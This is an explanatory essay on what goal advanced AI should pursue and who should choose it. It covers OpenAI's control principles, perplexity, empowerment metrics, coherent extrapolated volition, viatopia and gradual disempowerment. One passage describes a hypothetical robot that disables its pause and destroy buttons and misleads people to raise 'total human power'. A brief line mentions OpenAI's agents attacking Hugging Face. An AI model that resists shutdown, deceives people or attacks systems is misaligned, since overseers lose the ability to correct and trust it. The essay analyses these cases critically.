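A goal of human control would leave more of these judgments to people. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the statement *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI describes a "core belief" that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and that people should keep control of the future.

The statement proposes two principles for standards that all developers would share. The first would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second principle would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first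 threshold, OpenAI wants the test to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

Maximising empowerment and keeping control are different aims. An AI that cured every disease and ran every factory might give people far more options than they have today, even if nobody could switch it off. OpenAI would put control first in such a case, since it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control. This meets the checklist's requirement for an absolute limit and goes well beyond OpenAI's mission. But every powerful system brings some risk of losing control, and the statement does not specify how much risk would be too much.

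### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI proposes to base the thresholds mainly on *perplexity*, which it calls its closest approximation of "model IQ", together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

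log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Lower perplexity means better prediction. Suppose a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8. Its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08)/2 = 1.39, and its perplexity is e raised to that power, or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from this kind of prediction. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes him as saying that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once log-perplexity fell to about 0.76, and that he expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its own MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual,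 a model at 0.819 typically gives the correct token a probability of 44%, and one at 0.76 gives it 47%. Small differences could therefore matter a lot, so a limit would need precise measurement.

Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki acknowledges. Companies test on different texts, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. It also doesn't capture gains from techniques used after the initial training on text, such as letting a model reason step by step before it answers. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were almost three years apart, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

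The measure is also poorly suited to a limit set "relative to people". In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predicted text worse than even a small version of GPT-3, so by this measure AI overtook humans years ago. To find out how much smarter than people a model is, developers would need the other evaluations that OpenAI mentions but does not name.

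Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects to measuring intelligence on a single scale. It quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence, as a measurable capacity, had to mean "the capacity to do well in an intelligence test". But perplexity measures something definite, and a regulator could use it as a warning sign without settling what intelligence is. The objection is stronger against the phrase "model IQ", which suggests that two models with the same score have the same abilities.

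The educational technologist Stephen Downes makes a simpler complaint in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a commentary with the same title as the statement, which he calls a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". OpenAI gives no number for the limits and would let them rise over time, so for now no model could break them. Altman admitted as much when he called the proposal a high-level idea and wrote that "the details will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But Downes goes too far if he means that the principles are empty. A developer that accepted them would have to show that it could monitor a model before going further, and others could use the scores OpenAI has published to propose a number.

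### Microsoft's and Meta's alternatives

A year earlier, Microsoft and Meta had each proposed a different relationship between people and superintelligence. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) set out the plan of Microsoft AI, which he leads. He asked what kind of AI the world wants, and proposed systems that tackle particular problems, have limited autonomy and stay under human control. His examples were a personal AI companion, cheap clean energy and "medical superintelligence". Microsoft's diagnostic system had solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, against about 20% for doctors, though the doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books.

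Specialised systems could be easier to control, because a system that only diagnoses illness doesn't need the ability to run a company or write its own successor. Their purpose is also already specified. But it is difficult to keep them specialised when rivals sell something more general. In November 2026 Suleyman himself wrote, in a post that thezvi quotes, of delivering "safe, contained, and aligned AGI in the next few years", which would by definition be a general system.

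Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) that he wanted everyone to have a superintelligence that knows them deeply and helps them achieve their own goals. He contrasted this with a plan he attributed to others in the industry, in which AI does all valuable work and people live on handouts from its output.

Zuckerberg's vision does not require people to agree about what is good, which is an advantage given Arrow's theorem. But it promises what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment, in which a system serves its operator regardless of the effect on others. If two neighbours want opposite decisions about a new road, giving each a superintelligent system to lobby for them will not settle the dispute. A system that knows its users deeply could also influence what they want, and Meta has a financial interest in that influence because it earns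 nearly all its revenue from advertising.

Applying the checklist shows how much the three companies leave open:

| Question | OpenAI | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts? | People | People, with protection for the environment | Each user |
| What is a benefit? | Empowerment, agency and freedom | Solutions to specific problems | Reaching one's own goals |
| How are benefits shared? | Competition prevents a concentration of power | Companions and medical expertise for everyone | A superintelligence for everyone |
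| How far ahead? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| How much risk? | No figure | Avoid harm first, then accelerate | No figure |
| Absolute limits? | No surrender of human control | Humanity stays in control | None |
| Who may revise it? | "Society", by no stated procedure | Not stated | Not stated |
| What would show failure? | Thresholds for capability, but no measure of empowerment | No cheap, abundant clean energy by 2040; nothing similar for control | Not stated |

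### Empowerment measured in bits

OpenAI does not define empowerment, but researchers have had a mathematical definition since 2005, when Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed one. They treated an agent's actions as signals that it sends into its own future. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, describes the measure as the capacity of the channel from what an agent does to what it later senses:

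E = max I(A; S′)

Here *A* is the agent's action or series of actions, and *S′* is the situation that follows. *I* is *mutual information*, the number of bits that the action reveals about that situation. The maximum covers every way of choosing among the actions because the measure concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does.

If chance plays no part, empowerment is log₂ of the number of situations the agent can reach, so four reachable situations give 2 bits and eight give 3. The result of an action cannot carry more information than this. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) explains that the agent attains this maximum by picking one action for each reachable situation and using those actions equally often. Chance reduces empowerment. Two buttons that always lead to different results give 1 bit, but if each button produces the other's result 10% of the time, they give only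 0.53 bits.

The measure does not depend on what the outcomes are. Someone who can choose among four ringtones has 2 bits, and so does someone who can choose to study, emigrate, start a business or stay at home. More detailed versions share this limitation. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) counts whole paths instead of end points, so two roads to the same town count as two, whether or not anyone wants to go there.

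Empowerment is also hard to calculate. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to consider.

### Optimising human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose giving AI systems a related objective. They count the goals that a person could achieve and give more weight to those the person could achieve reliably. If V is the probability that someone would reach a particular goal if they tried, their power in bits is

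W = log₂ Σ V²

with the sum taken over all the goals they might have. Two goals that a person can reach for certain give log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Four goals that they could each reach half the time give log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

The formula also accounts for human error. In one model, people choose correctly less often as the menu of options grows. For a person with a certain level of skill, the best menu has six options, and the person picks the intended one about 60% of the time. Twenty options would leave the same person with about as much power as two. A system that maximised the older measure would keep adding options beyond six.

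This approach does not require a machine to know what anybody wants. A woman who has learned to ask only for a better stove still gains power when she becomes able to go to school. Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a locked door kept a person out of part of the grid. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The test shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but a simulation with one person and one door is little evidence of how it would work in a society.

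Human power and human control can conflict in this framework. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, analyse a robot that could disable its "pause" and "destroy" buttons. It would usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently remove the power its help gave people. If it judged its help valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them to cooperate. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, since the robot would cause them only when doing so increased total human power. OpenAI's statement would rule out disabling the buttons, so a developer that adopted both ideas would have to let an AI increase human power only in ways that kept the AI under human control.

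### Power used badly or held unequally

A measure that treats all goals alike gives the ability to poison a reservoir the same value as the ability to build one. Heitzig and Potham's partial answer is that poisoning people would destroy their power, so the robot would tend to withhold the means if it expected someone to use them. This works only if the robot predicts the harm correctly and the harm takes away people's options, which cruelty to animals might not do.

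Helping one person can also weaken another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examined 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52% of the layouts and saw no significant change in the others, but the user did worse as a result.

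Heitzig and Potham build a stronger preference for equality into their objective. In their simplest version, an AI tries to minimise the sum of 1/X over all people, where X is roughly the number of goals a person can reliably reach. Two people with two options each score 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them loses an option, and so has no choice left, while the other gains a million, the score is slightly above 1, which is worse. It would stay above 1 however many options the second person gained.

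That protection disappears when a third person joins them. Three people with two options each score 1.5. If one loses an option while the other two go up to ten each, the score falls to 1.2, and the AI would approve the change. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper gives the general rule. If each person's term is 1/X raised to a power ξ, then one person's last choice is safe against gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others who also started with two options. To protect it against gains by all 8 billion people now alive, ξ would have to be about 33. With ξ that high, a tiny gain for the least powerful person would outweigh almost any gain for everybody else.

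The objective also leaves out the power of AI companies and of the machines themselves. A robot that did scientific research might share findings that only it could understand, and so gain more power than the people it was helping. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman named the concentration of power in a single person or company as one of two ways AI could go very badly. OpenAI relies on competition to prevent this. Competition among a few companies might stop any one of them from dominating, but it would give little power to people who own none of them.

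## Goals that name a process, and the case for having no single goal

A goal that names an outcome, such as abundance or human empowerment, depends on the judgment of the people who chose it. If they chose badly, success takes humanity further in the wrong direction. Some philosophers therefore propose *process goals*, which describe how people should work out what they want and leave the answer open. Others think advanced AI needs no overall goal, because societies improve by fixing one problem at a time.

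### How values could become permanent

No regime has kept its values in force permanently. Founders die, their successors reinterpret what they wrote, subjects rebel and neighbours invade. *Value lock-in* is a state in which one set of values is fixed for a very long time and nobody can correct it. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make lock-in technically possible by removing the usual causes of change.

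A constitution is a short text that later readers can interpret as they like. A regime with AGI could store its founders' values in far more detail, as a working system that it could consult about new cases. Digital copies also don't have to drift from the original. Suppose each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage in a year, and the regime keeps three copies and restores any that disagrees with the other two. The majority is then wrong only if at least two copies are damaged in the same year, a chance of about 3 in a million. With five copies, the chance falls to about 1 in 100 million.

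The regime would not need loyal people either, because AI systems that shared its aims could run its government, army and police, and they would not grow old or change sides. Finnveden and colleagues think the regime could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if no rival was strong enough to overthrow it.

They claim only that such a regime is feasible. It would need AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend, which no company has yet shown it can build, and the great powers would have to join it or lose to it. Holden Karnofsky had earlier used the idea of lock-in to argue that this century could be the most important in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he conceded that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and that no in-depth technical report supported it. The 2022 paper fills part of that gap. A much shorter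 lock-in would also be serious, since several generations would live their entire lives within two centuries under the wrong values.

People have often been sure of values that their descendants rejected. Aristotle defended slavery, and in 1959 two thirds of the Swiss men voting in a referendum opposed letting women vote in national elections. The philosopher Evan Williams argued in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that our society is probably doing something terrible without recognising it, partly because there are so many ways to go wrong. Someone who is 97% sure that each of twenty common practices is acceptable should still see a 46% chance that at least one is unacceptable, if the judgments are independent.

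This is a good argument against certainty, but it gives no reason to trust later generations. We judge the past by present standards, so almost any course of history would look like progress to the people it produced.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should first work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and then act on that. He distinguishes a person's decision from their *volition*. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but defeat his volition. *Extrapolating* his volition means working out what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

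The AI would extrapolate everyone's volition in four ways:

- **People would know more**, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- **They would think faster**, and so consider more arguments and find better solutions.
- **They would be more like the people they wish they were.** If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI would leave the killing out.
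- **They would have "grown up farther together"**, so the AI would model how people influence one another as well as what each would think alone.

These predictions could be unreliable, so Yudkowsky defines three warning signs. *Spread* is unpredictability in what someone would want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a man would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

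*Coherence* is strong agreement among many extrapolated people, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Unlike a majority vote, it takes the strength of preferences into account. Yudkowsky suggests that a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%. If the strengths were 1 and 8, for example, the minority would win by 80 to 60. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to cause it, because a wiser future self's warnings deserve attention even when its positive instructions make no sense to us.

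Where people diverge, the AI should leave their options open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later restatement of the idea, notes that nearly everyone would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent the first and not interfere with the second. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes him as saying that "coherent" means the AI should act only where human wishes agree, not that they will turn out to agree. If they agree on nothing, the AI should stop safely rather than force an answer.

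The best argument for this procedure comes from imagining the ancient Greeks in charge of a superintelligence. If they had given it their own values, Arbital suggests, it might have pursued glorious deaths in battle forever. They would have rejected a list of modern values, so the most useful thing anyone could have given them was a method for discovering their own mistakes. We cannot rule out that we are in the same position, so we should use such a method too.

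### Why Yudkowsky called his essay obsolete

Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky stated in it that it was "already obsolete". He had mixed up two purposes. One was to describe an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure mainly for asking humanity what should replace it. The other was to describe a "Nice Place to Live", a world that people might want to stay in.

The rules about coherence suit a place to live, because they stop the AI from interfering wherever people disagree. In a starting procedure, they could make it too hard to move to something better, because people would have to compromise even on whether to stop compromising. Yudkowsky therefore wanted it to be possible to rewrite the whole procedure if there was strong enough agreement.

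So he dropped part of the text and kept the central idea. On Arbital he added the more important restriction that the proposal is far too complicated for the first very capable AI, which should do limited tasks. Everyone in a project might be able to accept coherent extrapolated volition as the aim of their second AI. This restriction makes the idea safer but less useful now, because the idea gives developers no guidance for the dangerous period before they have a system they can trust.

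### Whose volition, and whether it converges

Yudkowsky hoped the procedure would keep programmers from imposing their own morality. Baum (2020) replies that society has no single aggregate ethical view for an AI to find. Designers must first decide on *standing* (whose views count), *measurement* (how to identify those views) and *aggregation* (how to combine them), and each choice can change the result.

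Yudkowsky would give standing to all living people and nobody else. A commenter on Arbital lists some alternatives: weighting people by their present influence, giving equal weight to everyone who has ever lived, or giving weight to the people who would have existed in future generations. Yudkowsky argues that living people are the simplest group that includes everyone who could object, and that they could later decide to include others. That is a reason to expect less fighting over the AI, but it does not show that the choice is just.

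In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret compares excluding animals to extrapolating the values of only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Those people might care about everyone else, but nobody would accept the risk. Moret thinks the risk is greater for animals, since humans already cause them immense suffering for the sake of taste. It would be greater still if a future civilisation spread wildlife to other planets or ran vast numbers of digital minds.

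Yudkowsky answers that animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and that including them from the start could make a mistake permanent. He also expects that a minority who cared strongly about animals could protect them, because few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence had made everyone rich. His reply depends on people caring enough about animals after reflection, which Moret doubts. Moret allows that other considerations could outweigh his own argument.

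An AI could also extrapolate each person's wishes separately and grant them, which would resemble Mark Zuckerberg's plan for a personal superintelligence. Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point because separate individuals would have no way to rewrite the rules between them, whereas a collective procedure could later choose an individual one.

It is an open question whether human wishes converge, but Yudkowsky gives some reasons for hope. Many disagreements rest on factual mistakes that better information would correct. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, because each group hates a different enemy, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. But he admits that 80% of humanity might turn out to be selfish on reflection and vote to let anyone with enough computing power create digital minds and torture them.

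Yudkowsky's main safeguard is a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But moral progress can also look horrifying. Many Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, including the parts we are proudest of. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objects that the extrapolated values might seem alien or undesirable to us. Yudkowsky would expect some of that from any real improvement, but the judge then has no reliable way to tell progress from a fault in the machine.

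Aggregation can fail even if every prediction is right. Under one proposal, delegates bargain, and a randomly chosen delegate takes over if they reach no deal. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in this proposal. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Without a deal, the other 99% have an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore accept a deal that left them with nothing, and the 1% could take the entire future.

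Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that someone could also manipulate society's values to bias an AI that copies them. Extrapolation might undo the effect of propaganda by supplying better information, but it would not undo a change in which people were alive to be counted.

### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord leaves the thinking to real people and proposes that humanity proceed in three stages. It first reaches *existential security*, in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It then spends as long as it needs on a *long reflection* about what kind of future would be best. It sets out to achieve its potential only after that reflection. Ord asks that people be confident enough about the broad direction before taking each irreversible step, but they don't have to settle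 every question in ethics first.

This plan needs no machine that can predict what people would think, and everyone can see the arguments as they develop. Its weakness is that humanity has to avoid irreversible changes for long enough to finish reflecting. In a 2021 blog post called *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that small choices by many people often add up to changes that are too hard to reverse, so preventing irreversible change would mean controlling much of ordinary life. Only something like a world government could do that, and it might never give the power back.

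A pause works only if it binds everyone. If one group leaves early to settle space and claims distant resources, for example, nobody may be able to recall it. A weak pause would probably not last, since an arrangement with a 1% chance of breaking down each year has only a 37% chance of surviving a century. A pause strong enough to survive would need the kind of dominant institution that makes lock-in possible. The philosopher William MacAskill describes this "lock-in paradox" in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), arguing that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

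The Antarctic Treaty is a partial precedent for a pause without a world government. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it in 1959, suspending their disputes over territory in Antarctica and banning military activity there. The treaty is still in force, and life elsewhere has kept changing. But a country that held back from advanced AI might give up a great deal more than the little that countries gave up by leaving Antarctica alone. If the delay were long, some people would also die waiting for cures.

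### Viatopia

MacAskill has since proposed a more general aim, of which the long reflection is one version. *Viatopia*, an essay he wrote for the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". A teenager who has no idea what career to choose can still see that a good education will keep many careers open. Similarly, a society could seek things that would be useful whatever it later decided to do, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill adds that, to help it choose well, the society would keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values and arrange public debate so that better arguments win.

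MacAskill contrasts this with *utopianism*, which picks an ideal society and aims for it. Past utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, often look dreadful to later readers, and he expects ours to look no better. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. That approach is like a climber who only steps uphill and so stops at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a much higher one across a valley. He doubts that we can use it to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

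In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the footnoted version of the essay, MacAskill (2026) gives an exact definition of viatopia. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed *best feasible outcome*, which is an outcome so good that an informed observer today would see only a 1 in 10,000 chance of anything better.

Two hypothetical societies show how demanding and how lenient this is. Let the best feasible outcome be worth 100 and extinction 0.

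| Society | Prospects | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable and safe | Certain to reach 40 | 40 | No |
| Brilliant and reckless | 50% chance of 100, 50% chance of extinction | 50 | Yes |

The reckless society qualifies as viatopia despite a 50% chance of extinction, which is hard to reconcile with the "very low" risk on MacAskill's list. He intends the concept to suit many moral views and accepts that some of them would need a different definition. For views that reject numerical values, he suggests requiring a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an extremely bad one, which would exclude the reckless society. A society would therefore have to choose between the definitions before adopting viatopia as its goal, and that choice depends on how much risk it accepts.

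In the discussion below the essay, David Mathers asks why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The answer depends on the item in the list. People with very different ideals agree that they want wealth and safety from catastrophe, but they agree much less about which arguments are better, as the computer scientist Wei Dai points out. He thinks people would need a breakthrough in understanding how to reason about philosophy that was convincing enough for everyone to accept. Mathers also notices that the list leaves out concentrated wealth and power, even though a single ruler could provide most of the listed goods for a while and then close off every future but one.

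Another commenter, Simon, asks when MacAskill's approach would recommend anything different from ordinary problem-solving. He suggests that competitive markets, with taxes on externalities, might be the best route to viatopia. Ord replies that economic theory shows only that such markets can reach a point where nobody can gain without someone else losing. A world with one delighted person and 8 billion miserable ones could meet that condition, so a good outcome would depend heavily on redistribution. Simon agrees that redistribution matters.

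A reader of Forethought's newsletter has a more basic objection to the word "we", arguing that if humanity could hold a productive discussion about where it wanted to go, it would already have done so. This overstates the case, because governments have agreed on particular dangers without agreeing on much else. But viatopia does assume that somebody can act for society as a whole, and MacAskill does not identify who that is in his essay.

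### The case for no overall goal

Karl Popper gave the classic argument against grand plans in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He wanted reformers to practise *piecemeal engineering*, which means finding and fighting society's most urgent evils. People who disagree about the ideal society can often agree that hunger or unemployment is bad. They can also learn whether a small reform worked, and reverse it if it did not. When a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. Since people have no rational method for settling disputes about an ideal, Popper feared that planners would settle them by force.

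The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world without needing a new kind of politics. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and people adopting those products, and they expect adoption to take decades. American factories took about forty years to gain much productivity from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Slow adoption would give institutions time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor favour *resilience*, preparing society to withstand many kinds of failure, over drastic measures that make sense only if one forecast is right.

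The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face have since cast doubt on their thesis. Neither refutes the claim about diffusion, because faster improvement in a laboratory does not prove faster adoption outside it. But both weaken the assurance that institutions will have time to notice a problem, because a capable system can do harm before most of the economy has adopted it.

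Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues object to a single goal for a different reason. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), they question the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that reasonable people would agree on one ethics given enough time to talk under ideal conditions. They treat lasting disagreement as normal and want AI to help people live with it. They argue that systems should fit their context, communities should be able to customise them, and the rules should keep adapting. Many overlapping authorities should govern AI, with no single one in charge. A religious school and a secular clinic might then use assistants that discuss assisted dying quite differently.

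Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' call for many research goals is a similar view. The strongest argument for all these views starts from the premise that we are probably wrong about something important, which also supports process goals. If a hundred communities try different things, some will avoid any given mistake and the others can learn from them. A single worldwide procedure might find the mistake too, but if the procedure itself is faulty, there is nobody outside it to notice. Pursuing many goals can also start from existing institutions, without waiting for a worldwide agreement that may never come.

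Having no single goal works best when mistakes stay local. A school's choice of AI assistant affects few people outside the school, but a laboratory that takes a 5% risk of releasing a deadly virus imposes that risk on every community, including those that would have refused it.

### Outcomes that nobody chose

Choices that look harmless can also add up to harm. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions lose a reason to serve human interests, even if each system does what its operator wants.

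The changes could reinforce one another without an AI seizing power or anyone intending the result. A company that earns more by replacing its staff can spend the money lobbying for rules that favour automation. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to fear a strike or a tax revolt. As machines produce more of our culture, it may persuade people that these changes are natural.

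An invented example shows why sensible local decisions may not prevent this. Each of 100 companies can save 5 by replacing its workers, but each company that does so also reduces customer spending, which costs the 100 companies 10 in total, or 0.1 each. A company that replaces its workers therefore gains 4.9, whatever the others do. If all of them do it, each saves 5 and loses 10, so every company ends up 5 worse off, even though none could have done better by deciding differently on its own.

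*Gradual Disempowerment* is a theoretical argument, and no one has measured how much institutions' responsiveness depends on their need for people. Citizens could still vote to tax AI companies and share the proceeds. Loyal AI assistants might also help them spot the trend and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will be slow to use these powers and that the powers will weaken in the meantime.

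Popper's piecemeal method relies on being able to reverse a reform that went wrong. People who lose influence lose some of that ability, and by the time the harm is obvious, they may have little left to bargain with. A piecemeal reformer therefore can't safely treat the loss of influence as just another urgent problem, to be fought when it appears. Even those who reject an overall goal need at least one commitment that covers the whole system, which is to keep people able to change course. This is much less than a shared vision of the good life, and it is close to what MacAskill wants from viatopia, so the two sides differ less on this point than their names suggest.

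### What a process must settle in advance

A process goal can postpone some of the eight questions on the checklist, and it is sensible to postpone those on which people are most likely to be wrong. The three proposals do so to different degrees:

| Question | Coherent extrapolated volition | Long reflection | Viatopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts? | Living people, who may add others | Left to the debate | Left open |
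| What is a benefit? | Whatever extrapolated people agree on | Left to the debate | Left open, apart from goods useful for any aim |
| How are benefits shared? | Left to the procedure | Left to the debate | Left open |
| How far ahead? | As far as extrapolated people care | The whole future | The whole future |
| How much risk? | Stop if the predictions are too chaotic | "Low", with no figure | "Very low", though one definition allows far more |
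| Absolute limits? | None at the start | No irreversible step without confidence | None, though it favours keeping options open |
| Who may revise it? | The procedure can rewrite itself | No procedure | No procedure |
| What would show failure? | Nothing coheres, or the Last Judge says no | No test | No practical test |

A goal that names a process can leave open what finally counts as a benefit and how much the distant future matters. It can only partly leave open how to share the benefits, since people have to live on something while the process runs. A society that reflected for fifty years would need a rule for dividing AI's gains in those years, and whoever did well under that rule would have more influence on the final answer.

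The decision about how much risk is acceptable cannot wait either, because developers will keep making risky choices while people reflect. The process needs a limit on risk from the start, even if people revise it later.

Absolute limits are harder to get right. Yudkowsky left a bill of rights out of his starting procedure because he expected that, if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. Moral uncertainty is a reason for that caution, but it is also a reason to protect people's ability to discover errors. For example, a rule against imprisoning critics of the process would leave most moral questions open while protecting the people most likely to find mistakes in it.

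A process also needs a test for failure that outsiders can apply. If a small group captured the long reflection, it would still officially report that the debate was going well. Outsiders could check, for example, whether people who lost an argument could still publish, organise and reopen it.

A process also cannot determine its own first participants. It can add people later, as Yudkowsky intends, but somebody has to decide who takes part in the decision to add them. For example, a vote on whether sixteen-year-olds may vote needs a list of voters before it starts.

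## Who should decide the goal, and what trials of public decision have found

The fourth premise of the critics' argument is that people should collectively choose the goal for advanced AI, rather than leave the decision to company boards, officials or a panel of philosophers.

### The case for a public decision

The simplest argument for giving everyone a say over AI is that it will affect everyone. This argument supports a public say over dangers and over the distribution of power much better than a public say over products, because being affected by a decision does not always entitle someone to vote on it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband matters greatly to all four men, but it is hers to make. An AI company could say the same about what it builds with its investors' money. This is a fair defence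 of a writing assistant, but a poor one of a system that might kill people who never agreed to the risk.

Another argument starts from the fact that people hold very different beliefs about what is good. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that developers owe a justification to the people their systems affect. They reject two common targets for AI, following the user's intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, partly because neither provides that justification. They propose aligning AI with principles that emerge from a fair process. Gabriel had already argued that the main task is to find principles people can endorse despite their moral differences, not to identify the true morality. Voters who lose a fair election usually accept the new government while still opposing its policies, and people might accept a goal for AI in the same way. But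 people also disagree about which procedures are fair, so the argument works only if they disagree less about procedures than about goals.

The public also knows things that developers don't. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, describe a small focus group with teachers in Kolkata, who asked ChatGPT to write quiz questions. The two researchers expected complaints that the questions were too Western, but the teachers did not mind. One teacher worried instead that if teachers across the country used the same tool, students might learn to predict the questions. One informal session is weak evidence, but it shows how experts can look for the wrong problem.

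The Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is likely to be right. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of picking the better of two options, a majority of 101 voters will pick it about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each voter has only a 40% chance. The calculation doesn't hold when voters copy one another or all take their information from the same chatbot. It also assumes that one option is better, so it applies to whether a safety rule would work but not obviously to how much weight to give animals.

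### Himmelreich's objections

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) argues against having more people take a direct part in more decisions about AI. He holds that many of these decisions do not need a democratic mandate, and that existing institutions already handle much of the decision-making. Participation also takes time and money, which can create new injustices, and it may be the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted the demand for it. He adds that people who concentrate on AI may overlook other moral problems. He would prefer to make existing government officials and agencies more democratic.

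The time needed to consult everyone is a serious objection. If five billion adults each spent ten hours on AI policy, they would use as much time as 25 million people working full-time for a year. Organisers can avoid most of this by choosing a small group at random. A thousand people who each spent 40 hours would use as much time as 20 people working full-time for a year. But everyone else would have to trust that the thousand resemble them.

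Himmelreich's point about existing institutions is convincing for ordinary uses of AI, such as diagnostic software, which medical regulators can assess. It is weaker for a long-term goal, because no legislature represents all the people a transformative technology would affect. His alternative is also a form of collective choice, since elected governments oversee the agencies he wants to improve. So he objects more to one method of public decision than to the fourth premise.

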